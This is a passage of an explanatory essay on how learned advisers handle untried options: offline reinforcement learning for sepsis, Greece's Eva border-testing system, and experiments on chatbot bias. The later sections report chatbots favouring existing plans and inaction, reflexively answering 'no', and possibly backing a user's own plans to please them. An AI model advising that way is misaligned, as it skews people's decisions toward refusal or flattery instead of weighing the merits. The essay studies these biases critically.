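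No choice of penalty can make up for missing data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews what an agent needs to learn the best achievable value accurately. Arguably the weakest sufficient condition is that, for at least one optimal rule, the records cover every state and action the rule would use. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) notes that if the records don't cover the rule in question, an agent cannot reliably improve on existing practice without further assumptions. If C is the best treatment, the agent needs an outside assumption to justify giving it, for instance that it works like a related drug.

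Pessimism also makes an agent's success hard to interpret. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li and colleagues trained offline agents with deliberately wrong rewards, such as zero for every outcome or rewards that counted good results as bad. The agents still performed well on many benchmark tasks, because pessimism gave them an incentive to stay near the recorded behaviour, which was often competent. The tasks mostly involved simulated robots, so the result may not carry over to hospitals. Still, an adviser that matches good doctors may be reproducing their skill, and its advice might hardly change if it had been trained to pursue the wrong goal.

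None of these penalties accounts for the value of learning. Systems designed to explore often add a term like *c*/√*n* instead of subtracting it, which would raise B's score to 1.22 at *c* = 1, far above A's. A doctor treating one patient in intensive care has good reason to subtract the term, but a health service that will treat thousands of similar patients has reason to test B in a supervised trial.

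### Why records cannot score a departure

Before anyone follows a new rule, its designers want to know how well it would work. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to find out from records that a different rule produced. A common method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new rule would have chosen. Gottesman and colleagues explain the basic version, which estimates the value of a new rule π_e from *N* patients as

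$$\hat{V}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iR_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where *R* is a patient's outcome. The weight *w* compares how likely the new rule and the doctors were to choose the treatments that the patient received.

Doctors gave B to 9 of the 909 patients who received A or B, so under the rule "always give B", each of those nine gets a weight of 101 and the other 900 get zero. Eight of the nine survived, which makes the estimated survival rate 8 × 101 / 909, or 0.89. Although the calculation includes 909 patients, the estimate depends entirely on nine, and one more death among them would have lowered it to 0.78. For the rule "always give C", every patient has a weight of zero, so there are no outcomes to average.

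Sequences of decisions make this much worse, because the weights multiply. If doctors agree with the new rule on 70% of decisions, and each stay has 13 decisions, only about 1% of patients will have received the recommended treatment throughout. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned rule on 3,855 sepsis patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients also had unusually short stays, about 4 steps compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a rule that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

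Designers can soften the rule so that no weight is exactly zero. In its evaluation, the AI Clinician gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other doses. But a few large weights can still dominate. A standard measure of the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of a hundred patients has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about four patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the largest weights go to treatment sequences that the new rule favours and doctors rarely chose. The further a rule departs from usual practice, the fewer patients its score depends on.

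Such scores can also be badly wrong. On a scale from −100 to 100, the AI Clinician's designers estimated the value of its rule at 84.5 and that of the doctors' decisions at 56.9. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that in most of the designers' runs, a rule of never giving any drug also scored higher than the doctors' decisions. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same anomaly and explained that the only patients whose care matches a rule of no treatment are those whose doctors saw no need for treatment, and they are healthier than the rest.

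Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician's score had a similar flaw. The score gives almost no weight to cases in which the program would have done something very different from the doctors, whether or not its choice would have saved the patient. The program could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about patients who were likely to die. They also built their own version of the program, which recommended no treatment for one patient while the patient's blood pressure stayed too low for hours.

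Komorowski and colleagues replied that the rebuilt version used a different model and a small fraction of the data, and that one patient proves nothing. They added that a bias towards untreated patients would have led the AI Clinician to recommend fewer drugs if it had driven their result. Instead, it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This fairly answers the comparison with the no-drug rule. They largely agreed with their critics on the broader point, writing that little can be inferred when the two rules differ, whichever was right.

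Another way to score a rule is fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the results of following it. This method can score any rule, including one that calls for treatments missing from the records, but it has to extrapolate for those treatments. Rhee used it because importance weighting left an effective sample of about 94 of 44,894 stroke patients (0.21%). At first the learned rule seemed to beat the doctors by a small but statistically clear margin of 0.0101.

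Rhee then found a flaw in the reward, which depended mainly on how disabled patients were three months later. That disability depends mostly on how severe the stroke was to begin with, and doctors treat severe strokes differently, so the evaluation could mistake a difference between patients for an effect of treatment. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the margin fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. The data come from one national registry, but the result is a reason to be wary of claims that a program has found something better than usual practice.

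Gottesman and colleagues concluded that researchers should consider only treatments that doctors have used and treatment rules that resemble doctors' own, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". Three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote the paper. This is sound advice for choosing the next patient's treatment from records alone. As a general policy, it has the flaw that Manski found in deferring to the status quo, because a treatment that nobody gives will never appear in the records. An adviser that leaves C out should therefore report that it has no data on C, and the doctor should not take the omission as evidence that C is worse.

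### Vasopressin: advice to change usual practice

Offline learning can depart from usual practice. Guidelines for septic shock recommend starting with the vasopressor norepinephrine and suggest considering a second, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low, but they give little guidance on exactly when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin. The reward combined survival with short-term signs of recovery, such as better blood pressure and lower doses of norepinephrine.

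The researchers then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of them; under the rule, 87% would have received it. They would also have started it earlier, at a median of four hours after shock began instead of five, and when they were on about half the dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule.

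This is a large departure, but vasopressin was not an untried option. More than 3,000 patients in the test data had received it, at many stages of illness, and the agent could learn from that variation. It recommended using a familiar drug more widely and earlier. The study is good evidence that an agent can learn from records without reproducing the average doctor's habits, but it does not show how such an agent would evaluate a drug that is absent from the records.

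The agent also lacked the safeguards described above. *OVISS*, a review on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, notes that the agent's learning method could select actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, and did not penalise them for this. The recommendation might therefore reflect a real benefit that doctors had missed, or result partly from the kind of overestimate that produced "no treatment" for the sickest patients in the earlier experiment.

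Several of the study's checks weaken confidence in its result. The result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour time steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. With a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the reduction in the odds of death shrank from 19% to 9%, and the data were then also compatible with no reduction. An unrecorded difference between patients could explain the whole result if it changed both the chance that treatment matched the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. The reward is also debatable because, as The Bottom Line points out, it gave the same score to a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours as to one who died there after 44 hours.

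Evidence from outside the study is mixed. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths, though Kalimouttou and colleagues note that no trial has identified the best time to start it. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a commentary on an August 2025 observational study by Sacha and colleagues, concludes that the severity of shock matters more than arbitrary time limits, though starting early may still be reasonable for some patients. This only partly conflicts with the learned rule, which uses both the severity of illness and the time since shock began.

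### From records to the bedside

Researchers can test whether such advice helps by randomising patients or hospitals to receive it. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the AI Clinician's designers planned a trial in British hospitals. More recently, HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the vasopressin researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings. Kalimouttou and colleagues say bedside use would first require randomised trials.

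*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sepsis adviser on doctors, using written cases instead of patients. The adviser compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. On the records of 6,928 patients, its advice scored better than doctors' decisions overall, but this advantage disappeared in the cases with the widest range of plausible treatments, where doctors would most want help.

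The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 32% of the time. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it on the grid of doses, and these treatments were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

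A doctor can therefore improve on an adviser that suggests only treatments found in the records. But the experiment scored treatments by expert consensus, which also comes from past practice. If the best dose in one of the cases had been one that no expert would consider, a doctor who chose it would have received a low score, and so would an adviser that recommended it.

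## Greek border testing: an adviser built to try what it knows least

In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Unlike a sepsis adviser trained on old hospital records, Eva could run trials to fill the gaps in its data, and its designers made it use some tests on groups for which it had little data.

Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July because its economy could not take more losses, explains Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, in WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022). Many other countries quarantined all visitors, tested everyone on arrival or colour-coded whole countries by risk. Greece could not test everyone, because new laboratory machines took three to six months to arrive. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta) reports that Greece had enough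 tests for about 17% of arriving households in the peak season. Eva allocated these tests at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November.

### Estimating risk from a few positives

Before travelling, each household filled in a form with its country and region of origin and its members' ages and genders. Combining these details would have produced more than 500,000 groups, most of them nearly empty. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* how Eva kept the number small. It started with one group per country, then used a regression to look for regions, ages or genders whose results differed from what the country alone would predict. If Madrid stood out, Eva split Spain into Madrid and the rest. Over the summer, only a handful of regions stood out, and no age groups or genders.

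The virus spread so quickly that Eva used only the past 14 days of results. A group that nobody had tested in that time was therefore an untried option in Eva's data, even if border staff had tested thousands of its members a month earlier.

Only about 2 in 1,000 tests came back positive, so the raw share of positives was a poor guide for small groups. One positive among 50 travellers would suggest a prevalence ten times the typical level. The designers found that raw shares were less accurate overall than assuming that nobody was infected. They used a method called empirical Bayes instead, which pulls each group's result towards the average. For a group with *n* recent tests and *X* positives, the estimate is

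$$\hat r=\frac{S_0}{S_0+n}\,r_0+\frac{n}{S_0+n}\cdot\frac{X}{n}$$

Here *r*₀ is the average share of positives across groups, and *S*₀ is how many imaginary tests that average counts as. The more the groups differ beyond what chance would produce, the smaller *S*₀ is, and the fewer tests a group needs before its own results outweigh the average.

This is the same kind of calculation as the one with the Beta prior for the untried sepsis treatment, but the sepsis prior had to come from outside the hospital's records. Eva could calculate its prior from its own data because it had many comparable groups. It treated a group with no results as average, rather than as safe or dangerous.

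### One day's tests, with invented numbers

If Eva had tested only the groups with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and would have missed a sudden rise among them. It therefore ranked groups by a version of the Gittins index. The index λ solves

$$\lambda=\hat r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R-\lambda,\,0)\big]$$

where *R* is the group's true prevalence and γ sets how much future results matter. (This rearranges the equation in the paper's appendix, after correcting an apparent misprint in its last term.) The second term is an exploration bonus. It counts only the chance that prevalence is higher than λ, because Eva can stop testing a group that turns out to be safe. The bonus is small for a well-known group, whose prevalence is unlikely to be far above its estimate.

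Suppose an airport has 400 tests for the day, and more than 400 travellers arrive from each of three groups. Let *r*₀ be 2 per 1,000, *S*₀ be 500 and γ be 0.9. All numbers in this example are invented. Prevalence is per 1,000 travellers, and the pessimistic score is the estimate minus one standard deviation.

| Group | Recent tests | Positives | Estimate | Pessimistic score | Eva's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
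| A | 4,500 | 15 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| C | 4,500 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The pessimistic rule gives all 400 tests to A. It ranks B last, even below C, whose estimated prevalence is half of B's. A rule that used the estimates alone would also give every test to A. Eva's index puts B first.

B does not get all the tests, though. Results took one to two days, and Eva had to assign each day's tests in advance, so it could not use the first results to assign the rest. After assigning each test, it added the expected result to its data. For B that is 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative, which leaves the estimate at 2.0 but makes the estimate more certain. B's index drops to A's level after about 110 tests. By the end of the day B has about 120 tests, A has about 280 and C has none.

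Without this adjustment, B's index would stay at 4.2 and B would get all 400. The designers saw the same problem when they ran the method on real data for 1 September 2020. Without the adjustment, it tested more than half the travellers from a country with an estimated prevalence of 0.54 per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89 per 1,000. With the adjustment, it tested nearly everyone from the second country and very few from the first.

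The 120 tests would find an average of 0.38 infections in group A and 0.24 in group B, so testing B at this rate would miss only about one more infected traveller a week. The results would also update Eva's estimate for B. One positive would raise it to 3.2 infections per 1,000 tests, level with A's, and no positives would lower it to 1.6. The required premium here is negative, since Eva tests B even though its estimate for B is 1.2 infections per 1,000 tests lower than its estimate for A.

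Each point of entry also had its own limit on tests. Once Eva had picked a group, it looked at the ports where that group was arriving and chose the next traveller from the one with the most tests left. If B's travellers were landing both at the airport and on a small island with 20 tests, Eva would use the airport's tests first. That saved the island's tests for groups that arrived nowhere else.

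Some of the Greek experts and officials at first considered the exploratory tests wasteful. The designers showed them charts with a margin of error around each group's estimate, which made clear that a group with a moderate estimate and a wide margin could be dangerous.

### How many more infections Eva found

Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with four simpler rules, using the same number of tests at each port. The first was random testing, which Greece had originally planned. The other three allocated tests in proportion to a published statistic for travellers' home countries.

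| Rule | Infections found in peak season, as a share of Eva's | Eva's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 1.85 times |
| Cases per head | 69.0% (±9.4) | 1.45 times |
| Deaths per head | 72.7% (±10.6) | 1.37 times |
| Share of tests positive | 79.7% (±9.3) | 1.25 times |

After 1 October, fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of them, so choosing the right ones to test mattered less. Eva's gain fell to 1.36 times over random testing and to between 1.09 and 1.15 times over the published statistics. The Batch's *Who Needs a Covid Test?* reports that once vaccines and tests became easier to get, Greece set Eva aside and asked every visitor for proof of vaccination or a negative test.

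Nobody ran the four rules at the border, so the designers estimated what each would have found. They used a form of importance weighting, which weights each result by one divided by the probability of observing it. In an example that again uses invented numbers, two groups of 1,000 travellers arrive. Eva tests 900 of the first group and finds 18 infections, then tests 100 of the second and finds one. Each infection found in the first group counts as 1.11 (1 divided by 0.9) and the one in the second counts as ten (1 divided by 0.1), so the estimated total is 30. Testing half the arrivals at random would have used the same 1,000 tests and found about 15 infections. Eva found 19, or 1.27 times as many.

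As with sepsis, the answer depends heavily on a few results. If Eva had found no infections in the second group, its gain would have been 1.8 times, and if it had found two, there would have been no gain. The method also assumes that the travellers Eva tested in a group resembled those it let through. Still, this evaluation is more reliable than the ones for sepsis, because Eva's designers knew how the system had chosen whom to test, whereas sepsis researchers have to infer the doctors' rule from their records. Eva also gave every group a few tests, so the designers had some evidence about all of them, which helped them evaluate rules that Greece never used.

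The results do not show how much the exploration bonus contributed, because none of the four rules was Eva without the bonus. Bastani and colleagues attribute the whole gain over the published statistics to learning from recent test results, but a version that always tested the groups with the highest estimates would also have learned from those results, at least for a while. The comparison rules may also have been too weak, because testing in proportion to a statistic spreads tests widely, while Eva tested almost everyone in its highest-risk groups.

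The designers doubt that a better rule based on published statistics would have matched the adviser. Those statistics describe the people each country tested at home, and travellers to Greece were probably younger, richer and more willing to take risks. That is a good reason to collect data at the border, but random testing would also have collected it. The difference between travellers and people tested at home does little to show how many tests should go to the least-known groups.

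### When exploration is affordable

Eva could explore without losing much, mainly because each decision was small. Greece carried out about 5,400 tests a day, so wasting one mattered little, and what Eva learned from each test applied to every later traveller from the same group. Results were clearly positive or negative and came back within two days. If a group turned out to be safe, Eva could send its tests elsewhere the next morning. An exploratory test could still do harm, since an infected traveller from another group might go untested as a result, but five in six households already went untested, so this added little to the existing risk.

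To return results quickly, the system relied on 32 laboratories and 120 teams of nurses and doctors. Its designers planned to use no more than 80% of any laboratory's capacity so that delays would not build up. Eva could not have used results that took three weeks, because they would have fallen outside the 14-day window.

The same designers sensibly did not explore when they set up the laboratory network. Changing contracts in mid-summer would have been too expensive and risky, so they treated the choice as irrevocable. They estimated, partly from a pilot run, how many infections each arrangement would catch, and showed officials the options before Greece committed to one.

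Theory also suggests that how much to explore depends on the length of the project. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, studied a learner that starts with old data and can then try options. Over a short run, a pessimistic rule does well because it stays with options the data covers. An optimistic rule explores too much at first but does better over a long run. For a learner that doesn't know how long it will operate, they suggest starting with pessimism and gradually becoming more optimistic.

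Governments get very few chances to test pension reforms. A country usually has one state pension system, and it may take 20 years to see whether a reform leaves people with enough to live on, whereas Eva revised its estimates every day. Reversing a failed reform would not give people back the years in which they saved too little. A treaty is no easier to test, because other governments have to agree to it and may refuse to renegotiate.

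Parts of such policies can sometimes be tested on a small scale. A government could try a new default saving rate with a few employers and see within months how many workers opt out. But for the reform as a whole, an adviser can't justify a large exploration bonus by pointing to Eva. If the government would learn nothing from a trial in time to use it, the value of learning is close to zero, not negative, so any penalty needs its own justification, such as the difficulty of reversing the reform.

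Governments seem to have left decisions as large as lockdowns and travel restrictions to people. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review, describes Eva's deployment but found no lockdown or travel restriction that relied solely on reinforcement learning. In Greece, officials set the rules for whole countries, informed by Eva's estimates.

### Whether the bias comes with the method

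Reinforcement learning does not inherently favor or avoid untried options. The AI Clinician's designers excluded rare doses, the vasopressin agent had no such safeguard, and Eva's designers added a bonus for uncertainty. In each case, someone could have changed how the system treated untried options by editing a rule or a formula. Xiao and colleagues showed that worst-case theory does not determine whether a system should favor or avoid them either.

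Whether an adviser should favor options it knows little about still depends on whether it can learn from the results. Eva's bonus was useful because an overrated group soon produced negative tests and lost its place in the ranking. A sepsis agent trained only on old records gets no such correction, so much of its caution is reasonable.

Eva could also try only the options its designers gave it. It could send tests to a group that nobody had tested for two weeks, but it could not propose testing the waste water from aircraft or paying tourists to isolate. People proposed the most novel policy in this case, which was to let a learning system allocate a country's border tests, and the Greek government agreed to try it. As far as Eva's designers know, no government had done this before.

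## Existing plans, new plans and inaction: two framing experiments

Eva's formula shows how it treats a group it knows little about. A chatbot has no such formula, so researchers have to infer its leanings from its answers. One way is to describe the same choice twice, changing a single detail that should not matter, and compare the advice. Two teams have done this with language models. One varied whether a plan was already in place, and the other varied whether choosing an option required action.

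### The same plan, described as existing or new

A political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, given that the pause would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. The staffer then asks whether to repeal the pause, this time describing it as existing policy, and the chatbot advises keeping it.

This pair comes from an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo, published in *Environmental Research Communications* in October 2026. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the design. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They ran each scenario at every whole-percentage trade-off from 1 to 100, presenting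 the plan once as a new initiative and once as an existing one. Six chatbots each answered the resulting 4,800 questions, for a total of 28,800 responses. A separate AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

On average, the chatbots advised going ahead with 70% of the existing plans and 34% of the new ones. An adviser that considered only the trade-off would have backed both equally often. The 36-point gap means that, in at least 36% of the matched pairs, a chatbot backed the existing plan but not the identical new one. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire, making an option the status quo instead of an alternative raised the share of respondents who chose it by about 17 points, but the questions were so different that the comparison is only rough.

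Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers. A second chatbot would probably lean the same way as the first, so a government could not expect to avoid the problem by asking another one.

### Why the odds ratio is 7.5

The researchers also reported that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The percentages above give a smaller ratio:

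$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66}=\frac{2.33}{0.52}\approx 4.5$$

The larger figure probably comes from a regression that compares the two versions of a question while holding constant factors such as the scenario and the size of the trade-off. An odds ratio calculated this way is usually larger than one calculated from overall percentages, and neither is a mistake. As an invented example, suppose half the questions involve a small trade-off and half a large one.

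| Cost of the plan | Go-ahead if new | Go-ahead if existing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.5% | 90.7% | 7.5 |
| Large | 11.5% | 49.4% | 7.5 |
| All questions | 34% | 70% | 4.5 |

For either cost, the odds are 7.5 times higher when the plan exists. But odds rise steeply as a percentage nears 100. The 90.7% in the first row means odds of almost 10 to 1, and averaging it with 49.4% gives odds of only 2.3 to 1. How the researchers handled unclear answers could also explain some of the difference.

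The chatbots were about twice as likely to advise staying the course as changing. If few answers were unclear, they sided with the existing state of affairs about 68% of the time (the average of 70% and 66%) and with change about 32%. The subtitle of DeWeerdt (2026), *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, gives the figure as "7.5 times more likely", which is a misreading of the ratio.

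The range of trade-offs offers a more useful measure. If the percentage is always a loss, as in the turbine example, and a chatbot recommends a plan up to some maximum loss and rejects it above that, the averages imply a limit of 34% for a new plan and 70% for an existing one. A new plan would have to involve about half the loss to get the same recommendation. Real limits must vary a lot between scenarios, since the chatbot in the turbine example rejected the new pause at a loss of only 1%.

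That example also complicates the idea that chatbots talk people out of climate action. Pausing the turbines reduces their emissions savings, so the chatbot gave better advice for the climate when it opposed a new pause than when it favoured keeping an existing one. The researchers worry that a preference for existing arrangements will usually do harm, because most of those arrangements are high in emissions. That is a reasonable inference, but the policy experiment itself shows a preference for existing plans whether or not they help the climate.

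### Cars, recipes and heating

The same study included everyday questions. The researchers wrote 7,548 queries across all parts of the study and put each to at least six of 11 models. When a pretend user wanted to replace an old car, the chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric one if the old car was electric. The researchers call this result tentative. Much of this could be good advice, because someone who already drives an electric car probably has a charger at home and knows whether the range is sufficient.

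According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where such cars dominate new sales, than to users in Canada. But in both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them. Wynes takes this as a sign that the models are biased towards slower change than is needed.

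Old training data may be a simpler explanation for some of this result. A model's training data ends at its knowledge cut-off, and most of the text about cars in it is older still. If electric cars' share of sales has since risen, a model that accurately reproduced the market described in its training data would recommend too few of them. The same would be true of any other product whose sales had grown, even if the model had no preference for familiar options. Electric cars are also not an untried option in Norway or Canada.

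Answers to the recipe and heating questions showed no strong sign of status quo bias. About 40% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. These questions were less controlled than the policy dilemmas, where the researchers changed only whether the plan existed, so they are weaker evidence for or against bias. Still, the results suggest that the 36-point gap should not be assumed to apply to every kind of advice.

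### Inaction and the word "no"

Because keeping a policy usually requires no action, a chatbot that avoided action would have produced much the same result in the Waterloo experiment as one that favoured existing plans. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied the preference for inaction directly and compared models with people.

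The first study used 22 dilemmas. In 13 of them, a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, as in decisions about assisted dying or reporting misconduct at work. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 285 people from a representative American sample answered the dilemmas, as did four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1.

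In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The effect was very large in questions about helping others, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required action or inaction. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required inaction.

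If the two sets of questions were otherwise equivalent, the models chose inaction both times in about half of the cases. Plain selfishness cannot explain the figures, because the models were at least as altruistic as people in both conditions and were generous when that required no action.

The second study, with 474 new participants, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so rewording it could reverse the advice. A third study repeated both findings with everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. It had 491 participants, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). Rewording these dilemmas shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7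 points.

Telling the two tendencies apart takes several questions. The table adapts an example from 404 Media in which a roommate needs help when the user has an important call. In the first two questions the user is already on the call, and in the last two the user is sitting with the roommate before the call begins.

| Question | Always helps | Avoids action | Always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
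| On the call: do you leave it to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: do you stay on it? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

An adviser that avoids action gives the same answers to the first and third questions as one that always answers "no". The turbine questions have the same form. An adviser with either tendency would tend to answer "no" to both "Should we introduce the pause?" and "Should we repeal it?", and so would one that favours existing policy.

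A bias toward the word "no" is probably not the main cause of the Waterloo result. The chatbots' answers needed sorting afterwards, which suggests that they wrote out their advice instead of choosing between two words. The university also says the models answered "yes" to 70% of the existing plans when asked whether to proceed. A bias against action is harder to rule out. Separating it from a preference for existing policy requires cases like the expiring voucher law, where keeping the policy takes a vote. *CogBias* (2026) notes that Ritov and Baron separated the two biases in human subjects in 1992.

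Another possible cause is a tendency to please users by backing plans the chatbot takes to be theirs. In the existing version, the plan belongs to the staffer's own side, and the university's summary describes chatbots reinforcing decisions the user had already made. If the staffer had campaigned against the pause and had just replaced the officials who introduced it, the same tendency might have led the chatbot to recommend repeal.

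### Whether fine-tuning creates the bias

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version that its developer, Meta, fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had "induced the biases".

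If this claim is right, Llama's tendency to avoid action came from its later training rather than from its initial training on text about what people have done. That would count against the view that advisers are cautious because they learn from records of the past. Raters may, for example, have marked down answers that urged drastic action, since a chatbot that recommends a harmful act looks worse than one that recommends waiting.

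The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. A base model has not been trained to give advice. If it answered "yes" about half the time whatever the dilemma, it would show no preference for inaction, but only because it had no stable preferences. The base model's result is therefore informative only to the extent that its answers depended on the content of the dilemmas.

Centaur is the more useful comparison because it was trained to make choices. Its result shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases. But Centaur was trained to imitate participants in experiments, and people had shown much smaller biases than the chatbot, so the result may mean only that it imitated them well.

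All three versions also came from one family of models. The chatbot had been through several kinds of fine-tuning, so comparing the start and end of that process cannot show which kind mattered.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example answers that had been used to turn them into assistants. They fine-tuned each model on each set separately, repeated this three times with different random settings, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, including status quo bias. Models that shared a base had more similar scores than models trained on the same answers, which suggests that the example answers were not the main source of bias. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned.

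The two findings are compatible. Itzhak and colleagues report scores for one form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. So a bias can be barely measurable in a base model and appear after fine-tuning, as it did in Llama, while the base model still influences which biases appear. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves hidden tendencies that fine-tuning brings out.

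Their experiment also has limitations. They swapped sets of example answers but did not vary training on people's ratings of answers, which Maier blames. The models were small by today's standards. A similarity across 32 biases does not establish where any one of them comes from, so status quo bias could be an exception.

Neither study explains the Waterloo result directly. Cheung and colleagues tested for a preference for inaction, which may not have the same origin as a preference for existing plans. A convincing test would be to fine-tune one base model on example answers, train a copy of it further on ratings, and give both versions the turbine questions.

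### Whether newer models differ

The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are much less capable than today's best. Later work suggests that larger models have a weaker preference for inaction, though the evidence is less direct than it first appears.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. Both dilemmas in a pair have the same two possible outcomes, but doing nothing leads to one outcome in the first dilemma and the other in the second. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. A friend who can kill it painlessly either waits for the driver's instruction or will do it unless the driver objects. An adviser that favours ending the deer's suffering should recommend giving the instruction in the first version and staying silent in the second. Lee and colleagues counted a model as biased towards omission in a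 pair only if it chose inaction both times.

The eight models did this in between 6% and 55% of pairs. Within each family, the rate was lower for the larger model, falling from 55% to 30% for Google's Gemma, from 49% to 11% for Meta's Llama and from 27% to 17% for Alibaba's Qwen. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, but it chose *action* both times in 23% of pairs, so the framing still affected its advice, mostly in the opposite direction.

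These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues chose hard ones. They had a language model answer each dilemma from the standpoint of five moral philosophies, and kept the dilemmas on which at least two philosophies consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate across the eight models was about 30% on the selected dilemmas, compared with 17% on dilemmas drawn at random from the full collection.

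The design also does not resolve the earlier ambiguity. Answering "no" means inaction for both "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?", so a model that tended to answer "no" regardless of its meaning would score as biased towards omission. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" both when it meant agreeing and when it meant disagreeing.

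*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) studied this bias in 1.35 million trials on ten more recent models. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may favor the word "no", favor whichever answer comes last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang measured each influence separately by varying the wording, the order of the answers and their labels, for instance using A and B in place of "yes" and "no".

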